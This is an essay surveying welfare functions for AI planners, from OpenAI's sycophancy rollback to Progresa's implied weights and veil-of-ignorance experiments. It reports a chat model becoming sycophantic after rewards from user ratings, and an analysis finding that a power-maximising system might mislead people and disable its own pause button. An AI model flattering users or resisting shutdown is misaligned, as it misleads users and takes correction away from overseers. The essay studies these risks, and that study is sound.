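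OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment, and did not publish a test separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

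OpenAI's standard tests before the release looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. The trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up feedback, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it missed the same things as the new reward. OpenAI did not test specifically for sycophancy before the release. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

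By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release was complete, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. It also promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to block launches over poor behaviour even when the metrics look good, and to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

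The testers' doubts were the only evidence before the release that did not come from the measures OpenAI was optimising or from tests built for other problems. Detailed interviews with residents could provide a similar check on a welfare planner, if the interviewers had the authority to stop a policy that scores well. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than an instant reaction, but it may still reward flattery, because someone whom a chatbot has flattered for a year may be very satisfied with it. A hedonist might accept that as a good result if no harm followed, while a defender of idealised preferences would ask whether the person would still want the flattery after learning it was insincere.

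### Stray's proposal for community wellbeing surveys

Stray thinks that companies should respond to such failures by measuring wellbeing more directly. The proposal covers any large commercial system that optimises something, including the managers who run it, and has four steps:

1. Identify the community that the system affects, and involve it.
2. Choose a useful measure of that community's wellbeing.
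3. Use the measure to judge the managers' performance, as an objective for the algorithm, or both.
4. Evaluate the results and adapt.

The measures would come from established surveys and statistics, such as the OECD's Better Life Index, which includes life satisfaction, air pollution, long working hours and whether people feel safe walking alone at night. Experts have debated these indicators for years, so a company would not have to invent its own definition of a good life. The indicators can also cover people who don't use the product but are affected by it, whom counts of clicks and comments leave out.

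Giving the target to managers is the most original part. A ranking algorithm can only reorder posts, but a manager whose performance is judged on wellbeing could replace the ranking with a chronological list or drop a feature. Stray's example of a company overruling its own metric is YouTube, which for years aimed to increase watch time. It stopped recommending tabloid-style videos, such as one whose preview image showed a baby in a cooking pot. After three weeks, watch time in the affected group was down by half a percent, but after three months it was higher than before. A system that optimised watch time week by week would have brought the videos back.

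YouTube also began surveying users about particular recommendations in 2015, and later trained its recommender on signs of satisfaction as well as engagement. Stray considers this better than equating watch time with happiness. But a user can be satisfied with every video and still regret spending the evening watching them, which only a question about life as a whole would reveal.

Such questions are hard to use because many other things affect the answers. If life satisfaction falls in a city, the cause could be rents or the weather. A company could deal with this by giving a random half of its users a new version of its product and comparing the two groups' answers. If individual answers have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, as in the World Values Survey, reliably detecting an effect of 0.05 points takes roughly 33,000 people in each group. That is a lot for a government survey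 but not for a company with hundreds of millions of users. If the product also affects people who don't use it, the test would have to randomise whole towns or networks of friends, which would require more answers.

Facebook's experience shows a risk in the third step. The company already had a survey panel, but its ranking still rewarded outrage because it relied on predicted interactions that were easier to provoke than meaningful ones. An algorithm optimising for a wellbeing survey would need a similar predictor, which would have similar weaknesses. It seems safer to start with the managers and use the survey to decide which versions of a product to keep. Managers can game a target too, so someone outside the company should probably run the survey.

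Stray leaves two large questions open. One is whether companies would accept a product that is better for its community but may hold people's attention for less time. The other is how a community should take part in choosing the measure. The residents of a town can elect a council, but nobody has worked out who could speak for the users of a global platform, let alone for the people it affects who have never signed up.

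## Whether welfare should be the objective, and who sets the function

Stray's proposal assumes that a company should care about the wellbeing of the people it affects. Some philosophers and AI researchers doubt that wellbeing is the right thing for an AI system to maximise, and people who accept the aim still disagree about who should choose the function.

### The case for an explicit welfare function

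Developers may already be using welfare functions without realising it. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026) argues this about ordinary machine learning, where the usual goal is to make correct predictions about as many people as possible. That goal is a weighted utilitarian sum in which everyone has a weight of 1, and a person's utility is 1 if the model's prediction about them is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Using equal weights is a value judgement, even if it looks neutral, because it treats a correct prediction as equally valuable to everyone.

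A hospital might have to choose between two diagnostic models for 100 patients. Ninety have minor complaints, and ten may have a dangerous infection. One model is right about all 90 minor cases and four of the serious ones. The other is right about 83 minor cases and all ten serious ones. The first is more accurate, with 94 correct answers against 93. But if a correct answer is worth ten times as much to a patient with a serious case, the first scores 130 and the second 183.

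Rosenfeld and Xu want a planner to choose such weights openly. They recognise that this gives people a reason to exaggerate their need, because they know that greater need raises their weight.

Somebody chooses the weights whatever the objective is, but the thing being weighted isn't necessarily wellbeing. A loan applicant who badly needs money may gain nothing when a bank correctly predicts that they will struggle to repay. A lender that maximises accuracy is mostly serving itself, and calling accuracy a welfare function overstates how much it benefits applicants.

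*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) uses welfare functions to define what it would mean for an AI system to serve a whole society and not only its operator. In one of its examples, a developer builds a recommender to maximise engagement on a social network, learns that it is making politics more polarised, and carries on. The system does what its operator wants, but the operator ignores the harm to everyone else, which a system that maximised social welfare would take into account.

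Korinek and Balwit call this benchmark "ideal social alignment" and don't expect anyone to reach it. It requires a society that can rank all its options and fully controls the AI system. In theory a perfect altruist could run the system instead, but an altruist who misjudges what society wants, or misses a change in its wishes, becomes a dictator. They also warn that a bad welfare function does harm even if its author means well, and that the usual functions leave out moral duties.

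### Rights and the separateness of persons

One person can sensibly accept a painful afternoon at the dentist for healthier teeth later. Rawls objected that utilitarians reason about a whole society in the same way, although the person who suffers and the person who benefits are then different people, a fact philosophers call the separateness of persons. A planner that maximises a sum would ruin one life if enough other people each gained a little.

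Functions that favour the worse off only partly solve this problem. If everyone in a group has a wellbeing of 8, reducing one person to 1 increases Nash welfare when at least 209 others each gain 1%. With an inequality aversion of γ = 2, that number rises to 708. Maximin forbids the trade however many people gain, but it also forbids any loss to the worst-off person, even a trivial one that would save thousands of lives.

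Many philosophers would instead forbid certain acts before anyone counts the benefits. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, which applies Rawls's theory to AI, sets out his two principles. The first gives everyone an equal right to basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged and are attached to positions open to all. Rawls gave the first principle priority, so a gain in income could not justify a loss of basic liberty. Maximin, as economists use it, keeps part of the second principle and drops the first.

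A planner could respect rights by maximising welfare only among policies that violate none of them. The economist Charles Manski accepts that this can be coherent, but in *What is the General Welfare?* (2025) he complains that philosophers rarely explain which right should give way when two conflict, and often treat policies as either just or unjust, with no degrees in between. For example, a government that wants to find hungry families through their phone records has to weigh privacy against subsistence, and a list of rights doesn't determine how much weight each should get.

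Korinek and Balwit give a more practical reason to include rights. People who disagree about most policies may still agree on a few protections, and a society can write those down while leaving everything else undecided. This seems to be the best argument for including rights in a welfare planner, because it doesn't require everyone to accept the same moral theory.

### The experience machine and the utility monster

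Nozick's experience machine is a problem for any planner that maximises pleasure, since plugging everyone in, or more crudely wireheading them, would raise its score. Preference theories avoid the problem, and hedonists can answer that our reluctance to plug in is weak evidence against their view, because people dislike leaving the life they know and may not trust the machine to work. Neither reply helps a planner whose only data are ratings of how people feel, since people in the machine would give high ratings.

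Nozick also imagined a utility monster, a being that gains far more from everything it takes than other people lose. Suppose a city has ten units of resources to divide between Ana, who gets one point of wellbeing from each unit, and a monster, which gets ten points from each. The table shows how different functions would divide the units.

| Function | Units for the monster | Monster's wellbeing | Ana's wellbeing |
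|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum (γ = 0) | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| γ = 0.5 | 9.1 | 90.9 | 0.9 |
| Nash welfare (γ = 1) | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| γ = 2 | 2.4 | 24.0 | 7.6 |
| Maximin | 0.9 | 9.1 | 9.1 |

So inequality aversion answers the objection only if it is strong enough. At γ = 0.5, the monster still receives more than 90% of the resources.

Strong inequality aversion has the reverse problem. If the second person gained only a hundredth of a point from each unit, perhaps because of an illness that treatment barely relieves, that person would get ten times Ana's share at γ = 2 and a hundred times under maximin. Some people would accept this as what we owe the very ill, while others would say it wastes resources that could do Ana far more good.

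This problem can arise even if no utility monster exists. If a predictor overestimates how much one group gains from money, maximising the welfare function can give that group too much, just as Cara's generous use of the rating scale gave her too much influence over the choice of project.

### Adaptive preferences, autonomy and paternalism

People adjust their wishes to what they can get, which is a problem for any planner that relies on preferences or satisfaction. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum on this point. For example, two farmers may have the same income and health, but one has always been poor and rates life at 7, while the other used to be better off and rates it at 4. Under Nash welfare, a small gain in rating counts 1.75 times as much for the second farmer, so the planner favours that farmer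 even though the first has no more income and is no healthier.

One reply is to use idealised (fully informed) preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this works when people are only learning what they like, but less well when their values change through a new way of life or an oppressive or addictive environment, because the new preferences need not be better informed than the old ones. A planner could also combine a person's past, present and future preferences, but someone would have to decide how much each counts.

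Another reply is to measure what people have or can do. *The Political Economy of AI* (Kasy, 2024) describes two versions. Rawls proposed a list of "primary goods", such as health, rights, income and the social bases of self-respect, which people can use whatever their aims are. Sen proposed looking at people's capabilities, meaning the options actually open to them given legal, economic and cultural barriers. The two farmers would then count equally. These measures also make it easier to compare people, but somebody has to choose the list, which can be criticised as paternalistic.

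Adler and Decancq require a wellbeing measure to follow each person's own ranking. This removes one kind of paternalism, because the planner no longer decides what is good for Ana. But the planner may still choose for her. If it predicts that she would be happier as a nurse than as an actor, it has a reason to steer her towards nursing, and she may resent this even if the prediction is right.

A defender of welfare can include autonomy in what makes a life go well. The planner would then interfere less, since interference itself would lower Ana's score. Someone who thinks Ana has a right to run her own life will find this inadequate, because the planner would still override her whenever the benefit was large enough. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer an AI assistant that helps people make an informed choice and stays neutral about which option is best. This rule is attractive for an assistant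 with one user, but it doesn't help a city decide where to build a clinic.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more broadly to the assumption that AI systems should satisfy people's preferences, whether one person's or everyone's combined. They argue that people construct preferences from values and reasons, often on the spot, and sometimes can't rank two options because the values involved have no common measure. Someone choosing between a career in music and one in medicine may have no preference that a planner could discover, and this wouldn't show up in a single utility figure.

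They also point out that developers collect several different things and call them all preferences. In one example, users say they would enjoy a language model that can write copyrighted short stories. Adding up those answers might fairly reflect the users' immediate enjoyment. But the same users might oppose the feature if asked what would be right overall, and copyright holders might have a reasonable claim to a veto. Similarly, if most labellers don't notice a certain kind of antisemitic remark, a model trained on their pooled judgements of harm will learn to let it pass.

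The ideas they criticise include the central one in welfare planning, that a single powerful AI system could estimate humanity's social welfare function and maximise it. They think the computation is intractable. Following the economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, they argue that no central planner could gather and process the information that markets handle piecemeal. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's calculations for their own planner also suggest that the computation is intractable. But competitive markets are not a neutral substitute for a welfare function, because they give more influence to people who can pay more.

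Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system follow standards suited to its role, which the people concerned would negotiate. A medical assistant and a tax adviser would then follow different standards, and neither would try to improve the world in general.

This is a good argument against one all-purpose planner, but it still leaves room for welfare functions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward can suit a narrow task in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Choosing which villages get cash transfers seems to be such a task, and people might well negotiate a prioritarian function as the standard for it. Their objection to preferences also largely does not apply to measures based on health or capabilities. Negotiation can also suffer from unequal influence, since the people with the most to lose from a bad agreement often have the least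 power to refuse it.

### Preferences about duties and about the rule itself

Manski makes nearly the opposite complaint, that economists take too few of people's preferences into account. Their models usually assume that people care only about what happens to themselves, but people also care about how others fare and how a government treats them. Someone may want people with equal incomes to pay equal tax, or courts to follow due process, even when breaking these rules would leave everyone richer.

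In one of Manski's examples, a doctor who maximises average health should use every fact that improves a prediction, including the patient's race. Many American clinicians object to using race, and some medical centres no longer use it to predict kidney disease. Manski is sceptical of their arguments but recognises that patients might accept less accurate predictions to reduce racial disparities. Nobody knows how much accuracy patients would give up. If it is a lot, a welfare function that included this preference could favour dropping race as an input.

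A planner that includes people's preferences about how others live has to decide what to do about hostile ones, since some people want the government to discriminate against their neighbours. Counting these preferences gives bigots a say in how others live, but if the planner excludes them, it is no longer following people's actual preferences, and someone has to decide which preferences qualify.

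People also have preferences about the rule for combining everyone's wellbeing. If Ana, Ben and Cara saw the original estimates before choosing a rule, Ana would want maximin, because it selects her favourite, the education programme. Cara would want the utilitarian sum, which selects the park. None of the standard rules selects Ben's favourite, the clinic, but he is better off with the park than with education, so he would also vote for the sum. He and Cara would outvote Ana, even if neither cared about utilitarianism.

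Manski suggests that economists could ask people which social welfare function they favour. But when people disagree, the planner needs a second rule to combine their answers, and they may disagree about that rule too. At some point somebody has to choose a rule on the basis of argument or a fair procedure, without deriving it from anyone's preferences.

### Alternatives to maximising welfare

The computer scientist Peter Eckersley argued that AI systems that make high-stakes decisions shouldn't have one precise objective, because every way of scoring populations conflicts with some strong moral intuition. He proposed giving them uncertain objectives, such as a partial ranking of the options or a probability for each of several complete rankings.

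For the three projects, this might mean treating every rule from the sum to maximin as possibly correct. Every rule ranks education above the clinic, so the system could safely drop the clinic. The rules disagree about education and the park, so the system would pass that choice to the committee. Korinek and Balwit similarly recommend aligning AI systems only with rankings that nearly everyone accepts. This protects people from a system that is confidently wrong, but it leaves the most contested decisions unmade, and building nothing while the committee argues may be a poor choice.

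Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, would have an AI system increase people's power to pursue whatever goals they might have. The system doesn't need to know anyone's actual goals. It estimates the probability V that a person could achieve each possible goal, and adds up the squares:

X = V₁² + V₂² + V₃² + …

X is roughly the number of outcomes the person can reliably choose between. Someone who can bring about either of two outcomes for certain has X = 2. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, can get each result with probability ½, so X = 4 × (½)² = 1. Squaring therefore rewards the system for making people's choices reliable. Since probabilities can't exceed 1, nobody can become a utility monster just by wanting something intensely.

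Heitzig and Potham add up −1/X for each person, which is the isoelastic function with γ = 2 applied to options instead of wellbeing. A further exponent discourages the system from trading power now for power later. They chose the isoelastic function partly to protect a person's last choice. Taking someone from two options to one lowers the total by ½, and giving more options to one other person who already has at least two can't make up for that.

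The protection fails, however, when several people gain. If three people have two options each, the total is −1.5. If one of them drops to a single option while the other two rise to eight each, the total improves to −1.25. A right should protect a person however many others would gain, but this function guarantees that only when one other person gains.

Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small simulated grid in which a locked door blocked a person's way. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, opened the door and moved aside, without knowing where the person wanted to go. With only one person, the test couldn't show how the system would share power between people. Their analysis also finds that the system might have an incentive to mislead people about each other's behaviour if that helped them coordinate, and to disable its own pause button if it judged itself very helpful.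 It may also neglect happiness, since a lonely person can have plenty of options.

A more modest alternative is to use the welfare function only to advise officials. An AI system could estimate how each policy would affect different people and show officials which policy ranks highest under each function, as Kim and colleagues' short list does. Welfare could also be one constraint among several, like the wellbeing threshold that Hendrycks sketches. Either arrangement limits the damage from errors in the estimates. Officials may still come to approve whatever the system ranks first, so an advisory system needs people with the time and confidence to overrule it.

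### Who should set the function

Kasy argues that the public should control the objectives of AI systems. Each system maximises one measurable quantity, but people want different things, so almost every use of AI has winners and losers. Deciding whether the result is good means weighing one person's gain against another's loss. For a small change in policy, this takes the form

change in W = ω₁ × (change in V₁) + ω₂ × (change in V₂) + …

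where Vᵢ is person i's welfare, often expressed in money, and ωᵢ is that person's welfare weight. A group could then debate something fairly concrete, such as whether an extra euro for a poor family should count for twice or ten times as much as one for a rich family.

Kasy doesn't expect companies to choose these weights well, because they mostly maximise profit and adopt ethical commitments only as far as profit allows. Kasy argues that pressure has to come from outside, through laws, strikes, boycotts and journalism. Kasy also thinks self-determination is valuable in itself, so the people a system affects should help set its goals even if experts would set them better. They would also need some control over the data and computers, which Kasy calls the "means of prediction". They would exercise that control at many levels of society as well as in national elections.

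Zhi-Xuan and colleagues share this suspicion of developers. They expect commercial and national interests to prevent anyone from building an impartial planner, and fear that an attempt would mostly impose its creators' values. Public control would reduce that danger, but it would not protect a minority from a majority that gives it a low weight. Players voting on redistribution rules had the same incentive to give a minority a low weight. Public control also does not settle who belongs to the public. Kasy asks whether a social welfare function should include foreigners, future generations and animals, most of whom have no vote on it.

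Kasy also suggests inferring the weights that would justify a society's policies, and treating them as a measure of whose interests have power. Others hope to learn a planner's values in a similar way.

### Learning a function from decisions

If the city committee builds the education programme and counts everyone equally, an observer with the same estimates can infer that its inequality aversion is above about 0.57. Each further decision narrows the range. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) work out how much data is needed to infer a decision-maker's welfare function. They assume that the decision-maker judges policies by a power mean of people's utilities, perhaps with a different weight for each person, and that the researcher knows those utilities. The data are either the decision-maker's welfare scores for policies or its choices between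 pairs of policies.

When the researcher knows the weights, the number of scores required doesn't grow with the population, and the number of choices required grows only with the logarithm of the population. Having to learn the weights too makes both numbers grow slightly faster than the population. The method could therefore recover the inequality aversion of a government that treats people alike. Learning a separate weight for each citizen would take more decisions than any government makes, though learning weights for a few large groups might be feasible.

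Pardeshi and colleagues tested their algorithm with data from an American non-profit that passes on donated food. Earlier researchers had modelled how 18 people involved, including donors, volunteers and staff, valued the possible recipients. Pardeshi and colleagues chose a power and a set of weights, generated noisy judgements from them, and checked whether the algorithm could recover the power and weights. It recovered them more accurately as the data grew and the noise fell. But because the judgements were simulated, the test can't show whether real officials use anything like a power mean.

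The clinic shows what can go wrong when they don't. If the committee builds it, no value of γ can explain the decision if everyone counts equally. A weighted sum can explain it only if Ben counts for more than three times as much as each of the others. Perhaps the committee thinks Ben deserves this. It is at least as likely that the committee overestimated what the clinic would do for Ana and Cara, or that Ben's friends sit on the committee. The decision fits all of these explanations, and an AI system trained to imitate the committee would copy the mistake or the favouritism as if it were a value.

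### The weights implied by Progresa

In *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022) inferred the weights placed on different households in Progresa, a programme that began in Mexico in 1997. Progresa gave poor households about $20 a month if their children attended school and the family went for medical check-ups. Officials ranked households by a poverty score. A household can rank high because it would benefit a lot or because the government favours it, and the ranking alone doesn't show which. If one household gains twice as much as another but gets only one and a half times the priority, the ranking is consistent with giving the first 0.75 times the weight of the second.

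To separate the two, the researchers first estimated how much each household would gain. The government had started the programme early in 320 randomly chosen villages and later in 186 others. The researchers compared the two groups and used machine learning to predict the programme's effect on consumption, young children's sick days and missed days of school for different kinds of household. They then looked for the weights that best reproduced the official ranking of 6,642 households with children.

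Indigenous households had 47% higher priority than similar households. But they also gained much more from the programme, and the ranking fit a weight 11.7% lower than other households'. With equal weights for everyone, their priority would have been more than 300% higher. A household's implied weight fell by 0.14% for each 1% of extra income and rose by 5.7% for each extra member.

Björkegren and colleagues compared these weights with a 2021 survey of 315 Mexican residents, who said which households should get help and which benefits mattered most. The two sets of weights were broadly similar, though both were imprecise. The residents gave indigenous households a weight about 6% lower, which is statistically indistinguishable from equal treatment. They also valued preventing a child's sick day at about a third of a day's consumption, while the best estimate from the official ranking was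 below zero. The government is unlikely to have wanted children to be ill, so the negative estimate looks like noise or a side effect of how officials built the score.

The low weight on indigenous households may be a side effect too. Officials designed the score to identify low-income households, and they didn't yet have the trial results that showed who gained most. They could have valued indigenous families equally, or even more highly, and still produced this ranking. When the government introduced a new score in 2003, the implied weight rose to roughly that of other households, but this could have happened without any change in Mexico's values.

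Björkegren and colleagues accept that the weights they infer may differ from policymakers' real values. Officials may have been wrong about the programme's effects, or may have responded to something missing from the model. If an official favours one ethnic group and the analyst leaves ethnicity out, the bias can look like a preference about income. The method also assumes that nobody valued any outcome the analyst left out. When a policy results from bargaining, the weights may reflect each side's bargaining power rather than anyone's view of what is just.

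They therefore present the method as an audit. Officials who learn that their programme treats indigenous households as less important can defend that weighting or change the formula. This is much safer than handing the inferred weights to an AI planner, because people can reject them first.

### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

Ana, Ben and Cara each wanted the rule that suited them because they knew which project it would select. Rawls's thought experiment removes this kind of bias by placing people behind a "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their own position in society. Manski finds both this and Harsanyi's version ingenious, but doubts that either can show what real people would agree to.

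In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in five studies with 2,508 online participants. Each participant played a tree-harvesting game with an AI assistant and three other players, who were actually bots. Some positions produced far bigger harvests than others. Participants told the assistant either to help the most disadvantaged players or to collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those who were already doing well. Some participants chose behind the veil, before learning their position, and others chose afterwards.

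In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were significantly more likely to help the disadvantaged than people who knew their position. Their odds of helping were between 2.2 and 9.3 times as high. In the largest study of the basic game, the ratio was 2.6, which would raise the share of people who help from 50% to 72%. The effect appeared even when the researchers told participants that the other players were bots.

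The researchers also tested whether people stood by their choice by moving them to new positions after the game and asking whether they would choose the same principle again. In the second study, when the original choice now worked against them, 66% of participants who had chosen to help the disadvantaged from behind the veil kept to it, compared with 30% of those who had chosen it without the veil. Among those who had chosen to maximise the harvest, about 30% kept to it in both groups.

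Weidinger and colleagues think concern for fairness explains the results better than caution does. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5%. But people gave these explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying a decision they had made for other reasons.

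In the fifth study, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the two principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the veil no longer had a significant effect. That study had only 235 participants and may have missed a small effect. But the result also suggests that phrases like "most disadvantaged" were partly responsible for the veil's effect. If so, whoever writes the options on a public ballot would have considerable influence over the answer.

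The experiments also offered just two principles, so a planner can't use them to determine how much priority the worst off should get. Choosing to help the disadvantaged in this game is consistent with both maximin and many milder prioritarian functions. To distinguish between these, researchers would have to vary how many trees the group gives up for each one that goes to the poorest player, and find the point at which people behind the veil switch principles.
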